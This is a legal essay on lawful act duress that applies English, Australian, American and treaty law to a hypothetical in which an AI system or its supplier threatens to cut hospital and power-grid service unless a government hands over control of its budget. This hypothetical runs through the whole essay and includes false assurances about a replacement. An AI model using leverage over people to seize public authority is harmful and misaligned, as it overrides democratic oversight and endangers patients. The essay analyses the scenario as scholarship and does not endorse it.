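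This test is especially useful when an AI system makes the threat, because a judge would not have to work out what the system or its owner believed. Leggatt did not think relief should depend on whether the defendant thought its conduct was justified. Courts already undo some contracts where nobody has behaved wrongly, for example because one party lacked the capacity to make them. Leggatt thought duress could in principle cover someone who exploits another's extreme vulnerability to obtain agreement to a wholly unreasonable demand, which fairly describes the test case.

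Leggatt answered the complaint about uncertainty by arguing that courts would intervene only where the demand and the means of enforcing it were "completely indefensible". He added that enforcing basic standards of honest dealing is part of commercial law's purpose. Lord Burrows still thought a judge's view of what is reasonable was too unstable a basis for undoing contracts.

### Proportion and fit

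James Edelman and Elise Bant would compare the lawful threat with the threatening party's legitimate interest in what it demands. If the two are out of proportion, the pressure is illegitimate. The Privy Council reasoned similarly about the special forces soldier, relying on the army's legitimate concerns about secrecy. An AI supplier has a legitimate interest in being paid and in limiting its liability, but it has none in governing, and the harm it threatens is enormous.

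Even so, Edelman and Bant might not find duress. They approve of judges' reluctance to treat commercial threats as disproportionate and would make exceptions only in very unusual cases. They expect courts to intervene more readily against non-commercial threats, such as a threat to spread rumours about a company. The test case is hard to classify because the supplier threatens a commercial act to gain political power.

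According to Garske, most recent Australian authority favours a disproportionality test. In *Thorne v Kennedy*, Justice Nettle suggested asking whether the pressure went beyond what was reasonably necessary to protect legitimate interests. Appeal courts in Victoria and Western Australia have asked whether there is a reasonable or justifiable connection between the pressure and the demand. But the High Court of Australia has not yet decided whether lawful act duress exists at all.

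Garske objects that this test ignores how the victim came to be in trouble. He imagines that the charterers in *The Cenk Kaptanoglu* turn down the owners' offer and go to another shipowner, who also wants a waiver, but of a claim about an unconnected contract. The threat and the interest are the same, but the new shipowner did nothing to cause the emergency, so Garske thinks there is a strong argument that this pressure is legitimate. His example is a good reason not to rely on proportion alone, but it does not help a supplier whose demand is itself objectionable.

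He also argues that duress concerns how someone came to agree, not whether the resulting terms are fair. This goes too far, because English judges look mainly at the demand when the threat is lawful, and nobody can assess a demand without considering what it would give the person making it.

Shmilovits proposes a narrower comparison between the threat and the type of transaction. A threat to stop supplying fits a negotiation about supply, but not a transfer of political authority, so this approach would probably favour the government. It might leave less room for disagreement than a general test of reasonableness. But people can describe a transaction in more than one way, and the supplier would call this one a renewal with conditions.

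Garske also rejects other recent proposals for where to draw the line. Michael Dimarco and Alexander du Maurier would find duress where someone intentionally makes another party vulnerable and then exploits that vulnerability with a threat. This test would cover the cut in capacity, but Garske points out that it should also have covered the airline's treatment of Times Travel. Iona Branford and Jodi Gardner would require a direct connection between the lawful threat and earlier unlawful conduct. They would therefore focus more on the supplier's liability for the blackout than on the budget.

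Henry Cooney and Harry Sanderson would have judges consider whether the demand and the threat were reasonable, whether the defendant acted in good faith, and whether it exploited the other side's vulnerability. Most of these factors would favor the government. But judges could weigh them differently, so a business would struggle to predict the result.

### The American rule

An American rule comes closer to describing the test case. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists some improper threats in section 176(1), including any threat of criminal prosecution. Lord Hodge quoted this list but found little guidance in the part that relies on a general duty of good faith, which English law does not have.

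He did not quote section 176(2), which is more useful to the government. It applies only when the resulting exchange is on unfair terms. A threat is then improper if carrying it out would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person who made it, if earlier unfair dealing has made the threat significantly more effective, or if the threat is otherwise a use of power "for illegitimate ends".

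The part about unfair dealing would cover the false assurances about a replacement, whether or not the government was waiving a claim. Even a bare refusal to renew might be improper, because a supplier that carried out its threat would lose the contract and perhaps gain nothing. The government could also argue that a company uses power for illegitimate ends when it uses control of a power grid to gain control of a budget. That seems right, but "illegitimate ends" is no more useful to a judge than "illegitimate pressure".

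American judges have used similarly broad language. In *Machinery Hauling, Inc. v. Steel of West Virginia* (1989), a dispute between a freight company and a steel company, the West Virginia Supreme Court defined economic duress to include "wrongful, oppressive, or unconscionable conduct" that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative. Such breadth can make the law indeterminate, and the legal scholar Kostritsky's *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases* begins its account of the case law with that problem.

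Some Canadian judges have gone further and questioned whether the pressure needs to be illegitimate. Lord Hodge noted that the Court of Appeal of New Brunswick criticised this requirement in 2008, largely because it was unclear when pressure stopped being legitimate. Without the requirement, the government's case would depend mainly on causation and the lack of alternatives. The government would probably win, but so might many businesses that had to accept a bad price.

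### Garske's case for unconscionability

Garske prefers Lord Hodge's standard to all of these. He accepts that "unconscionable" is an umbrella term that takes its meaning from decided cases, but thinks it is the only standard that explains why forged documents, misleading assurances and threats to prosecute a relative should have the same result. Judges already apply it elsewhere, for instance when one party knows the other has made a serious mistake about a contract. He also thinks it is reasonable to expect people to accept some uncertainty about conduct this bad, and points out that cricket survives even though its laws let the umpire penalise anything he considers unfair.

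He adds that English judges have had little trouble with the standard since 2021. In 2022 one judge held that a creditor could properly threaten to enforce debts unless it received personal guarantees. In 2023 another struck out a plea of duress that fit neither of Lord Hodge's two categories and had no reasonable prospect of success.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem because the people claiming duress lost, and results are easy to predict when a doctrine almost never applies. *Times Travel* is a better test. Leggatt and Lord Hodge both described unconscionability as a high standard, but Leggatt approved of the trial judge's decision that the airline had used illegitimate pressure, while Lord Hodge thought it had only bargained hard. A business would therefore not learn much from the term "unconscionability" about which pressure is illegitimate.

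Garske suggests that in new situations judges consider whether the threat was out of proportion to the demand and whether the demand was made in bad faith. If either is missing, he thinks duress will be particularly hard to establish. If the AI system simply refused to renew, the government would have a very strong argument that the threat was disproportionate, but no argument that the demand was made in bad faith. Garske also reads *Smith v William Charlick*, the wheat board case, as deciding that an exorbitant condition for entering a contract is never illegitimate by itself. A sympathetic judge could use his flexible standard to help the government, but his own reading of the cases weighs against a finding of duress.

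### The case for abolition

The most certain rule would be that lawful acts never amount to duress. Davies and Day argued for this rule before the UK Supreme Court's decision, and the Court of Appeal of New South Wales had already adopted it in *Karam* (2005). The directors of a company in serious financial difficulty had given a bank personal guarantees and mortgages over their own property in return for its help. The judges refused to set these aside. They thought limiting duress to unlawful conduct would avoid the vagueness of "illegitimate pressure", and that other doctrines and statutes could deal with lawful pressure.

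Under this rule, a supplier that broke no law could keep the budget even if it had cut capacity first or demanded a waiver in bad faith. The government could probably still get out of the agreement if the supplier had threatened to report the minister, because judges could go back to calling such cases undue influence. Otherwise, its chances would be poor. Lord Burrows noted that almost all successful English claims about unconscionable bargains involved individuals with some mental weakness, such as inexperience or confusion in old age. He did not rule out a claim by a company in a very weak bargaining position, but a government with its own lawyers would struggle to argue that it had not understood what it was signing.

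Some of these contracts might fail for reasons unrelated to coercion. The American legal scholar Elhauge points out that coercion does not matter if an agreement would be illegal anyway, usually because it harms other people.

Lord Burrows was also wary of relying on *Karam*, because Australian statutes may have influenced the result. Australian consumer law prohibits unconscionable conduct in supplying goods and services, and lets judges consider the parties' relative bargaining strength. An English court that followed *Karam* could not apply those statutes.

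Graham Virgo thinks only unlawful threats should count as economic duress, but he would let the victim of a lawful threat recover what it gave up if the defendant's conduct was unconscionable. In practice this is close to Lord Hodge's position. Mindy Chen-Wishart and Jodi Gardner have argued that the UK Supreme Court left lawful act duress in a "zombie state", so formally abolishing it might change few results.

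Most objections to a wider doctrine concern ordinary business. A rule limited to demands for public authority would leave ordinary contracts alone, since suppliers rarely demand such authority from their customers. Lord Burrows was willing to let judges identify other unjustified demands, which leaves room for such a rule. Lord Hodge welcomed the suggestion that the doctrine might cover non-commercial threats, because controlling them would not conflict with the statutes on unfair terms and consumer contracts.

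The hard part would be deciding what counts as public authority. Governments willingly pay companies to run prisons and assess benefit claims. A supplier that wanted the final say over hospital purchasing, or over where to build new power lines, could argue that it was only asking for an ordinary outsourcing contract.

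## Does it matter if a government is threatened, or if lives depend on the service?

English judges have been most wary of lawful act duress in bargaining between businesses. In the dispute over the stolen cigarettes, Lord Justice Steyn pointed out that CTN was not a consumer and had no "protected relationship" with Gallaher. He left open how the law might treat such threats outside commerce.

The law guards against abuse of trust in protected relationships, such as that between a solicitor and a client. A government and its software supplier do not normally have such a relationship, because each has its own lawyers and looks after its own interests. That might be different if ministers had relied on the AI system for advice about renewing its own contracts, but the claim would then be one of undue influence. The government would do better to argue that a company that threatens hospitals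 to gain political power is not engaged in ordinary commerce.

### A soldier's secrecy contract

*Attorney General v R* (2003) arose outside commerce. R, a special forces soldier, had to sign a confidentiality agreement or go back to his original regiment. He had belonged to the Bravo Two Zero patrol, which Iraqi forces captured during the 1991 Gulf War. *Who Dares Whinges* (2003), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, recounts that former members of the patrol later published books about the mission. The army wanted to prevent more such books, so it asked its special forces to promise in writing not to disclose their work without permission.

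A contract normally requires each side to give something, so the Privy Council (2003) had to consider whether the army had given R anything in return for his promise. It decided that the army had, because it had in fact let him stay. A party can therefore meet this requirement by not carrying out its own threat, and the AI supplier could make the same argument about renewing its service.

R lost even though the dispute was not commercial, but Lord Scott dissented on undue influence. In *New PC Decision*, Neyers (2003) singled out this dissent as a notable feature of the case.

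A court later enforced the same kind of contract in *Ministry of Defence v Griffin*. 5RB, a barristers' chambers, explains that Griffin had to ask permission before disclosing anything, but could ask a court to review a refusal. A government that let a private supplier make the final decisions on its budget might have no comparable way to challenge them, which would make the supplier's demand harder to defend than the army's.

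### Ukraine's loan from Russia

*The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023) is more directly relevant because a government claimed to be the victim. In late 2013 Ukraine was considering an association agreement with the European Union. It decided not to sign, and in December it borrowed $3 billion by issuing notes, a kind of bond, all of which Russia bought. The notes paid 5 per cent interest a year and fell due two years later.

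Denny and Hodgson point out in *Case Comment The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* that the contracts chose English law and gave the English courts exclusive jurisdiction, although the dispute had no factual connection with the UK. An English company, Law Debenture, was trustee of the notes. Ukraine paid about $233 million in interest, but on 21 December 2015 it refused to repay the loan. By then Russia had invaded Crimea and purported to annex it. Law Debenture says in its *Update on Supreme Court Proceedings* (2023) that it sued in 2016 at the direction of the noteholder, Russia.

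Ukraine said it had borrowed under duress. According to Conventus Law, it complained that Russia had put economic pressure on it by restricting trade and by threatening to restrict trade further, withdraw from joint industrial projects, and have Russian banks start insolvency proceedings against Ukrainian businesses. Ukraine also alleged threats of force. An adviser to the Russian president had spoken in support of partitioning Ukraine if it signed the agreement with the EU.

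Law Debenture replied that this was a simple debt claim and that the allegations would not matter even if they were true. It asked for summary judgment, which a court can give without a trial if the defence has no real prospect of success. Mr Justice Blair granted it in 2017. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision on duress in 2018, in a joint judgment. Lord Justice Sales wrote most of the section on duress. David Richards, who also sat on the appeal, wrote the leading judgment against Times Travel the following year.

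The UK Supreme Court heard four days of argument in December 2019 and another day in November 2021, three months after deciding *Times Travel*. In March 2023 it unanimously allowed Ukraine to defend the claim at trial, but the judges disagreed about how much of its defence should go ahead.

### Sanctions and threats of force

Lord Reed, Lord Lloyd-Jones and Lord Kitchin wrote the majority judgment, and Lord Hodge agreed with it. They held that the economic pressure could not amount to duress. States have restricted trade for political purposes since classical times, and English law had never treated this as duress. Some sanctions are admirable. The majority could therefore not regard trade restrictions as inherently illegitimate.

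Ukraine also argued that Russia's restrictions broke treaties between the two countries. English judges do not generally enforce treaties that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and the majority saw no reason in principle to use such treaties as a guide to what is illegitimate. One state's pressure on another might therefore be legitimate under English contract law even if it broke a treaty.

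Lord Carnwath dissented. He thought it unnecessary to separate the economic threats from the physical ones, because Ukraine had described a single campaign. He also found it hard to see why a court judging how one state had treated another should ignore the legal standards that govern relations between them.

His second point is persuasive, because Lord Hodge asked in *Times Travel* whether the stronger party's conduct was reprehensible, and breaking a solemn promise seems relevant to that. But if breaching a treaty made pressure illegitimate, English judges would have to decide trade disputes between foreign governments whenever one of them owed money under an English contract. The majority's approach avoids this difficulty.

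Carrying out the threats of force, by contrast, would almost inevitably have meant violence against Ukrainian soldiers and civilians and damage to property, so the majority held that these threats could be duress of the person and of goods. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Allows Ukraine to Defend Claim Under Eurobonds* (2023) describes this as apparently the first case on duress by sanctions or threats of force against a state. Mitchell's *No Ordinary English Contract Dispute* calls the ruling that a state can rely on threats to its population or territory an "important, and new, proposition".

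A state has no body to injure, so the majority had to accept that threats to its people can put pressure on the state. This helps the government in the test case, which would also be worried about its citizens rather than itself.

Russia's economic pressure still matters at trial as context. The UK Supreme Court said Ukraine's case will be stronger if the trade restrictions made the threats of force more effective. A country already short of money, for example, might be less able to withstand a military threat.

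The same reasoning would apply if a foreign state threatened to make its AI companies stop serving another country. On its own, that threat would look much like a trade restriction. If the foreign state also threatened to attack, a court could consider how much harder it was for the threatened government to resist when its hospitals and power grid were about to lose their software.

A private supplier acting for itself may have almost as much freedom as a state, even though it can't claim to be practising statecraft. English judges regard refusing to deal as a normal part of business, much as the majority regarded sanctions as a normal part of foreign policy.

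The March 2023 judgment established that threats of force against a state can be duress, but left the disputed facts, including whether Russia made such threats and whether they influenced Ukraine, for a High Court trial. The UK Supreme Court's page on the case, last updated in April 2024, lists nothing after that judgment, though it would not necessarily record a trial in a lower court.

If Ukraine won, it might also have to return the $3 billion it received. Denny and Hodgson note that a party who sets a contract aside may have to return any benefit it received. The government in the test case would be in a better position because it could take back authority over its budget, though it might have to pay a fair price for the service it had used since the renewal.

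### Threats to the person that break no law

The majority in the Ukraine case also said that a threat to the person can be duress even if it is lawful. They had a practical reason to ask only whether the threat was illegitimate. If duress required an unlawful threat, an English court might have to decide whether Russia had broken international law, and English courts generally avoid ruling on the validity of a foreign state's official acts.

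Garske thinks legal writers have consistently overlooked this kind of lawful act duress. The best authority for it is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Royal Boskalis Westminster N.V. and Others v. Trevor Rex Mountain and Others* (1997). A joint venture of Dutch companies was dredging an Iraqi port near the Kuwaiti border when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations imposed sanctions, and Iraq responded with a law seizing the assets of companies from countries that had enacted the sanctions.

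The companies had to negotiate to get their ships and workers out of Iraq, which kept raising its price. Iraq was holding their whole fleet and threatening to use 123 European employees as human shields by keeping them at places its enemies might otherwise bomb. The companies had another 356 employees in the country. In December the companies signed an agreement that gave up claims worth about 84 million Dutch guilders and returned 24 million guilders to Iraq. Iraqi secret service officers told the project manager that they would kill him if he revealed the agreement, and he destroyed every copy he had.

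The question of duress reached the English courts through an insurance claim. The companies had insured the fleet against war risks, and they asked the insurers to pay the value of the abandoned claims, which they described as a ransom. The insurers argued that the companies had not lost those claims, because no court or arbitrator would hold the companies to an agreement obtained by such threats. The Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith called it "duress of the most extreme kind" and thought any civilised tribunal would refuse to enforce the agreement.

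Iraqi law governed the agreement and did not prohibit the threat at the time. Garske explains that the court still held the pressure illegitimate under English law. A government cannot make a threat to people's lives acceptable by first changing its own law to permit it.

Another of the UK Supreme Court's examples is a threat to commit suicide unless someone signs a contract. Suicide is no longer a crime, and the person making the threat is the only one in physical danger. The judges drew on *R v Martin* (1989), a criminal case in which a banned driver said he drove because his wife threatened to kill herself if he did not. The Court of Appeal held that such a threat could give him a defence.

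Another example is a threat to hurt someone when the threatening party has a legal right to do so. Garske imagines a ship's master in the days of flogging, who has the power to flog an officer and threatens to use it unless the officer gives up his share of prize money. He also cites *McLarnon v McLarnon* (1968), in which a father told his seventeen-year-old daughter that he would put her in a convent unless she married. The father apparently had the right to do this, but the court held the marriage void for duress.

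This has limits. Denny and Hodgson note that a threat of force may be justified, for example in self-defence. But in all these cases, having a right to do something did not give anyone a right to bargain by threatening to do it.

### Stopping a service that keeps people alive

If a threat to stop the AI service counted as a threat to the person, the government would be in a much stronger position. The threat would be illegitimate unless the supplier could justify it, so the government would not have to prove that the supplier made a dishonest claim or engaged in reprehensible manoeuvring. As with any duress of the person, the supplier would have to prove that the danger to patients played no part in the decision to sign, which it could hardly do. If the threat is only a refusal to deal, the government must meet the tests for lawful act duress, and it would probably fail.

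The supplier in the test case is threatening to stop doing something that keeps people safe. No reported English case decides how to classify that threat. It differs from Iraq's threat to put people in danger and Russia's alleged threat to attack them.

English law usually treats causing harm differently from failing to prevent it. A stranger who watches someone drown in shallow water generally commits no crime. In the law of negligence, Lord Reed has described this as the distinction between making things worse and failing to make them better. On that view, a company that refuses to sign a new contract has failed to make things better.

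Failing to act can sometimes be a crime. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter because his contract obliged him to shut the gate at a level crossing, and he left it open and a train killed a man. The AI supplier is similarly obliged to provide its service while its contracts last, but it is threatening to stop only after they end.

People who create a danger may also have to do something about it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally started the fire and then ignored it. A supplier that lied about a replacement has helped to create the danger it now threatens to ignore, so this reasoning applies more strongly to it than to a supplier that won its contracts honestly.

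Whether conduct counts as an act or an omission can depend on who does it. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords allowed doctors to stop tube-feeding Tony Bland, who had no prospect of regaining consciousness. Lord Goff treated this as an omission, because the doctors would be letting him die of his existing condition. But he said that an intruder who maliciously switched off a patient's life support would be acting, because the intruder would be interfering with treatment that someone else was giving.

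Both sides could use this example. The government would compare the supplier to the intruder, because its hospitals want to go on treating their patients and an outside company is about to stop them. The supplier would reply that the intruder interferes with the hospital's machine, while the supplier is only withdrawing its own service. But the comparison with the doctors would not help the supplier much. The law let the doctors stop because continuing no longer benefited the patient, whereas the patients in the test case plainly need the service.

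The supplier's best argument concerns medicines. Between 2016 and 2019, NHS England and the drug company Vertex could not agree on a price for Orkambi, a treatment for cystic fibrosis. They eventually made a deal, after patients' families campaigned for one. If refusing to sell a life-saving product were a threat to the person, a health service could agree to a high price and later set the contract aside. The company would have to prove that patients' need had not influenced the decision to buy, even though people buy medicine because patients need it. Very few companies could safely sell essential goods under such a rule.

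The government's best reply is to ask what would happen if the threatening party left people alone. The dredging workers would have gone home without Iraq's interference, but cystic fibrosis patients would still be ill if the drug company had never existed. In the test case, some patients would die if the supplier disappeared tomorrow, but if it had never arrived, the hospitals would still have their old systems and the staff who knew how to run them. Whether the supplier is endangering the patients or merely declining to help them depends on which of these situations a judge uses for comparison.

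For a plain refusal to renew, a judge would probably compare the patients' position with their position if the contracts ended. The threat would then count as a refusal to deal, however many people depended on the service. The government agreed that the contracts could end on three months' notice, and it could have kept a backup. If the judge instead used the patients' position before the service was introduced, any supplier whose product replaced something else could never safely leave.

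The government has a better argument if the supplier threatens to cut capacity by four fifths while the contracts are still running. The supplier is then proposing to interfere with a working system that is helping to treat people. The supplier will argue that the contract allows the cut, which would be a good answer to a claim of economic duress. But a right to harm someone does not make it legitimate to bargain by threatening that harm, just as the ship's master could not bargain by threatening a flogging. Applying this to software would be a new step for a court, but a smaller one than treating every refusal to supply as a threat to the person.

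### One thousand pounds or no rope

English courts have long set aside salvage agreements where the rescuer threatened only to withhold help. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), two ships were in danger of colliding in bad weather. The master of a tug offered to help for "£1,000 or no rope", and the master in difficulty agreed. The court refused to hold the shipowner to this price and awarded the tug £200.

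Lives were at risk in an earlier case, *The Medina* (1876). A ship carrying about 550 pilgrims had been wrecked on a rock in the Red Sea. The master of a passing steamer refused to take them to Jeddah for less than £4,000, and the master of the wrecked ship accepted. The court set the agreement aside as inequitable and awarded £1,800 instead.

These cases resemble the test case. The rescuers had not caused the emergencies, made dishonest claims or tried to escape a debt. They had only used their position as the sole source of help. The rule did not require them to have done anything wrong beforehand, which makes it much more generous than Lord Hodge's. The court could also replace the bargain with its own assessment of what the help was worth. In the test case, a court could leave the supplier with a fair fee and the government with its budget.

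The supplier answers that salvage is a special subject. Specialised maritime courts developed the rules and had long experience of deciding what a rescue was worth. They also wanted to reward rescuers well, so that ships would stop to help. An international convention on salvage, which has the force of law in the UK, now lets a court annul or change a salvage contract if someone made it under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable. No equivalent rule covers software contracts, or even rescues on land.

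Lord Denning tried to generalise from these cases in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975). He listed salvage, duress and undue influence among several doctrines that he thought all rested on inequality of bargaining power. The House of Lords disapproved of this general principle ten years later, and Lord Hodge's judgment in *Times Travel* is inconsistent with it. A lawyer for the government would therefore need a narrower argument, perhaps that a court can undo an inequitable contract made to save lives in an emergency.

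That argument is worth making, because a rule limited to inequitable terms and immediate danger to life raises less concern about ordinary bargaining. A drug company could still ask for a high but defensible price. But an emergency that a supplier announces three months in advance is less sudden than a shipwreck, and a court might ask why the government had made itself so dependent.

Even if a court rejected the comparison, it could still hold under Lord Hodge's test that a demand was unconscionable, partly because people would die if the government refused.

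### Can a government sign away its powers?

The supplier might have a different problem. A public body cannot always give up its powers by contract, even if nobody has threatened it.

In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), a harbour authority was buying land under powers given by Parliament. To reduce the compensation it had to pay, it promised never to build on the land in a way that cut the owner off from the harbour. The House of Lords held that the promise was invalid because the authority could not bind itself and its successors never to use powers that Parliament had granted for the public good.

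In *The Amphitrite* (1921), Rowlatt J applied a similar idea to central government. During the First World War, British officials promised the Swedish owners of a ship that it could leave if it brought approved cargo to Britain. The government later refused to let it go, and the owners sued. Rowlatt J rejected the claim because a government cannot use a contract to restrict its future executive action on matters that concern the welfare of the state. He made an exception for commercial contracts, and later judges have doubted how far his principle goes.

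The principle must have limits, because every contract restricts what a government may do later. In *Birkdale District Electric Supply Co v Southport Corporation* (1926), an electricity company with statutory powers had promised not to charge more than the neighbouring town did. The House of Lords upheld the promise because it was compatible with the purposes of the company's powers. Electricity businesses normally fix prices, but governments don't normally let an outside company decide how much to spend on schools, police and hospitals.

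If the UK government signed the contract in the test case, the supplier would struggle to enforce it. Ministers cannot spend public money without Parliament's authority, and they cannot promise that future Parliaments will follow a supplier's instructions. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a court hearing an ordinary contract claim cannot order the central government to perform the contract. The supplier might ask for damages, but it would first have to show that ministers had the power to make such a promise.

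A foreign government could find it harder to rely on its own constitution. Ukraine argued that it lacked the capacity to issue the notes and that its finance minister lacked the authority to sign for it, partly because the loan exceeded limits in Ukrainian law. The UK Supreme Court rejected both arguments. A state that the UK government recognises has full capacity to make contracts under English law, whatever its own constitution provides, and Ukraine had led the trustee to believe that the minister had authority.

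The argument about authority might still work in the test case. Conventus Law records that the trustee had acted on 31 similar issues of Ukrainian bonds before, all signed for by the finance minister, and had no reason to be suspicious. Unlike borrowing, transferring control of a budget to a software company is not routine for a government, so a supplier would have good reason to ask whether the minister who signed had the power to do so.

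These rules would make the contract hard to enforce, but they would not keep the service running. A supplier whose contract turned out to be void could still refuse to continue. If the government had no alternative, it might do as the supplier wished year after year, even though the law did not require it to.

### Treaties signed under pressure

Treaty law distinguishes force from economic pressure much as the majority did in the Ukraine case. Under article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The article does not mention economic coercion.

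The states that negotiated the convention deliberately left out economic and political pressure. Nineteen states, most of them developing countries, wanted the article to cover it. Many had recently become independent and knew that a powerful trading partner could get its way without sending soldiers. Western states objected that nobody could say where ordinary bargaining ended, and that states might use the rule to escape treaties they no longer liked. The developing countries did not press their proposal to a vote. The conference instead adopted a declaration that condemned military, political and economic coercion but did not void treaties obtained through it.

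English judges have since had largely the same argument about monopolies. Most treaties are between states of unequal strength, so a rule against economic pressure could put very many of them in doubt. Without such a rule, a poor country has little protection if a rich one threatens its food supply or access to medicine.

Treaty law is stricter about threats to the people who negotiate. In March 1939, Hitler and Göring pressed the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, through the night to sign away his country's independence, and threatened to bomb Prague. Under article 51 of the convention, consent obtained by coercing a state's representative has no legal effect. The lawyers who drafted the article meant it to cover a threat to ruin a representative's career by exposing a private indiscretion.

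The convention does not apply to a contract with a private company. But if a foreign state owned the AI supplier, the two governments might sign a treaty instead. That treaty could be without legal effect under article 51 if the foreign state had obtained it by threatening to expose the finance minister's bribes, but it would probably be valid if the threat had been to switch off the hospitals' software.

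## Would cutting off the service be lawful in the first place?

Lawful act duress matters only if the supplier is legally free to stop the service. If a contract or statute obliges it to continue, threatening to stop is a threat of unlawful action, which Lord Scarman regarded as illegitimate whatever the demand. The government would then not have to prove dishonesty or reprehensible manoeuvring.

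*B & S Contracts v Victor Green* (1984) shows how much easier such a claim is. B & S had agreed to put up stands for an exhibition at Olympia in London. Just before the opening, its workers refused to start without more money, and B & S made it clear that the stands would not go up unless the client contributed £4,500. The client paid because a cancelled exhibition would have ruined its reputation with exhibitors. The Court of Appeal let the client recover the money because B & S had in effect threatened to break its contract.

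For unlawful act duress, the threatened act has to be unlawful. Times Travel, a travel agency, accepted that the airline's failure to pay commission, which was a breach of contract, did not make its case one of unlawful act duress. Lord Burrows agreed in the UK Supreme Court, because it was the airline's lawful threat to stop dealing with the agency that made the agency sign.

If the threat is unlawful, the government may also be able to get a court order within days compelling the supplier to continue the service. It might then have a reasonable alternative to signing, so a plea of economic duress could fail. That would matter little to most governments, because the order would let them keep both the service and their money.

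### Water and electricity

Parliament has long restricted suppliers' freedom to withhold some essential services. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, a water company in England and Wales must supply homes with water for domestic purposes, and customers can sue if a breach of that duty causes them loss. The company must usually supply businesses too, on terms the regulator can set if the two sides cannot agree. It may disconnect some customers for not paying, but Parliament has banned this for homes, hospitals, schools, prisons and several other kinds of premises.

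Electricity works differently because one company runs the wires and another sells the power. The Electricity Act 1989 obliges the local network company to connect premises when the owner or occupier asks. Companies that sell to households must, under their licences, offer a contract to any household that requests one. They may disconnect a customer for debt only as a last resort, and never between October and March if they know the customer is a pensioner living alone.

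A water company that told a hospital to sign away its budget or lose its water would therefore be threatening to break the law. A software supplier has none of these duties. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator, a public body that works under a licence, must balance the grid. If the operator bought its balancing software from the supplier in the test case, it would still have to balance the grid after the software stopped, and the supplier would owe it only what the supplier had promised in their contract.

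The common law has an older rule that might apply more widely. In *Allnutt v Inglis* (1810), the London Dock Company had the only warehouses in the port where importers could store wine before paying duty on it. The judges held that a company with such a monopoly had to accept goods at a reasonable price. The Privy Council applied similar reasoning in *Minister of Justice v City of Lévis* (1919), after a Canadian city cut off the water to a government building in a dispute about the charge. It held that the city had to supply the building for a fair price.

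Both monopolies came from legislation, and in *Times Travel* the judges left the control of other monopolies to Parliament. The AI supplier holds its position because it won contracts and no other supplier is ready to take over. A court would have to extend the old rule a long way to cover it, though an official decision allowing only this supplier to run the grid would make the case more like the dock company's.

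### Old debts and insolvent customers

Insolvency law forbids gas, electricity and water suppliers from threatening to cut off an insolvent company unless it pays its old bills. Before 1986, according to The Gazette's *The continuation of supplies during insolvency proceedings*, they could demand full payment of those bills before continuing supply. An administrator trying to save the business had to pay, even though other creditors might get almost nothing.

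Section 233 of the Insolvency Act 1986 stopped suppliers from making payment of old bills a condition when an administrator or liquidator asks for a continued supply. Suppliers can insist that the person running the insolvency personally guarantees the new charges, as Kingsley Napley notes.

The section originally covered utilities and telecommunications. CMS's *Administration and the protection of essential supplies* explains that amendments in force since 1 October 2015 added a wide range of IT suppliers, including those that provide computer hardware and software, technical assistance, data storage and processing, and website hosting. An AI service that schedules operations or processes payments would almost certainly count as software or data processing.

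Suppliers could still write contracts that ended automatically when the customer became insolvent. Section 233A, headed *Further protection of essential supplies* (2015), stops essential suppliers from relying on such terms when a company enters administration or a voluntary arrangement with its creditors, provided the contract dates from October 2015 or later. According to Pinsent Masons, a supplier can still end the supply with the consent of the administrator, or of a court that finds the supplier is suffering hardship. It can also do so if new charges go unpaid for 28 days, or if it asks for a personal guarantee and does not get one within 14 days.

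The Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020 added section 233B, which applies to suppliers of almost all goods and services. According to Fieldfisher, the section is meant to stop suppliers from demanding payment of old debts as a condition of continuing supply, or from using the insolvency to raise prices. Most of the exceptions concern financial services, and they include operators of payment systems, so section 233B might not cover the payments part of the test case.

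These sections treat creditors more strictly than the law of duress does. An insolvent company usually owes the old bills, and the supplier honestly believes it does, but the demand is still unlawful. Gallaher, by contrast, demanded money that CTN did not owe and kept it. Parliament was protecting the other creditors, who would lose if one supplier could use its importance to get paid first. The sections do not require judges to decide whether anyone behaved reprehensibly.

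The rules would barely help the government in the test case, because they protect companies in formal insolvency procedures, which a state cannot enter. They also prevent a supplier from ending a contract because of the insolvency, but do not appear to affect a right to end it on notice without a reason. If a company that ran hospitals for the government became insolvent, however, the AI supplier could not demand payment of its unpaid bills as a condition of keeping the operating theatres on schedule.

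### When a dominant firm must supply

Competition law comes closer to the test case. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position in a UK market, and EU law has a nearly identical rule. A victim can sue for damages or an injunction, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, can order the firm to stop.

A dominant firm can normally choose its customers. The leading case on the exceptions is *Bronner* (1998), from the EU's Court of Justice. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6 per cent of daily circulation. Its rival Mediaprint had nearly half the market and the country's only nationwide system for delivering newspapers to homes early in the morning. Bronner offered to pay to use the system, and Mediaprint refused.

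The court said the refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the daily newspaper market, if nothing could objectively justify it, and if home delivery through Mediaprint was indispensable to his business. He could use the post, shops and kiosks, so it was not indispensable. He would have had to show that a second delivery system would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's, not just that a small newspaper could not afford one.

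In February 2025 the same court relaxed these conditions for platforms that their owners have opened to others. Enel X had made an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points, and in 2018 it asked Google to let the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it about €102 million. Google argued that drivers could still use the app on their phones, so access to Android Auto was not indispensable.

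Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own. The judges held that refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse if it harms competition, even if the other company could survive without access. Google could justify refusing if the app would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible to support. Otherwise it had to create what the app needed within a reasonable time, and could charge a fair amount for it.

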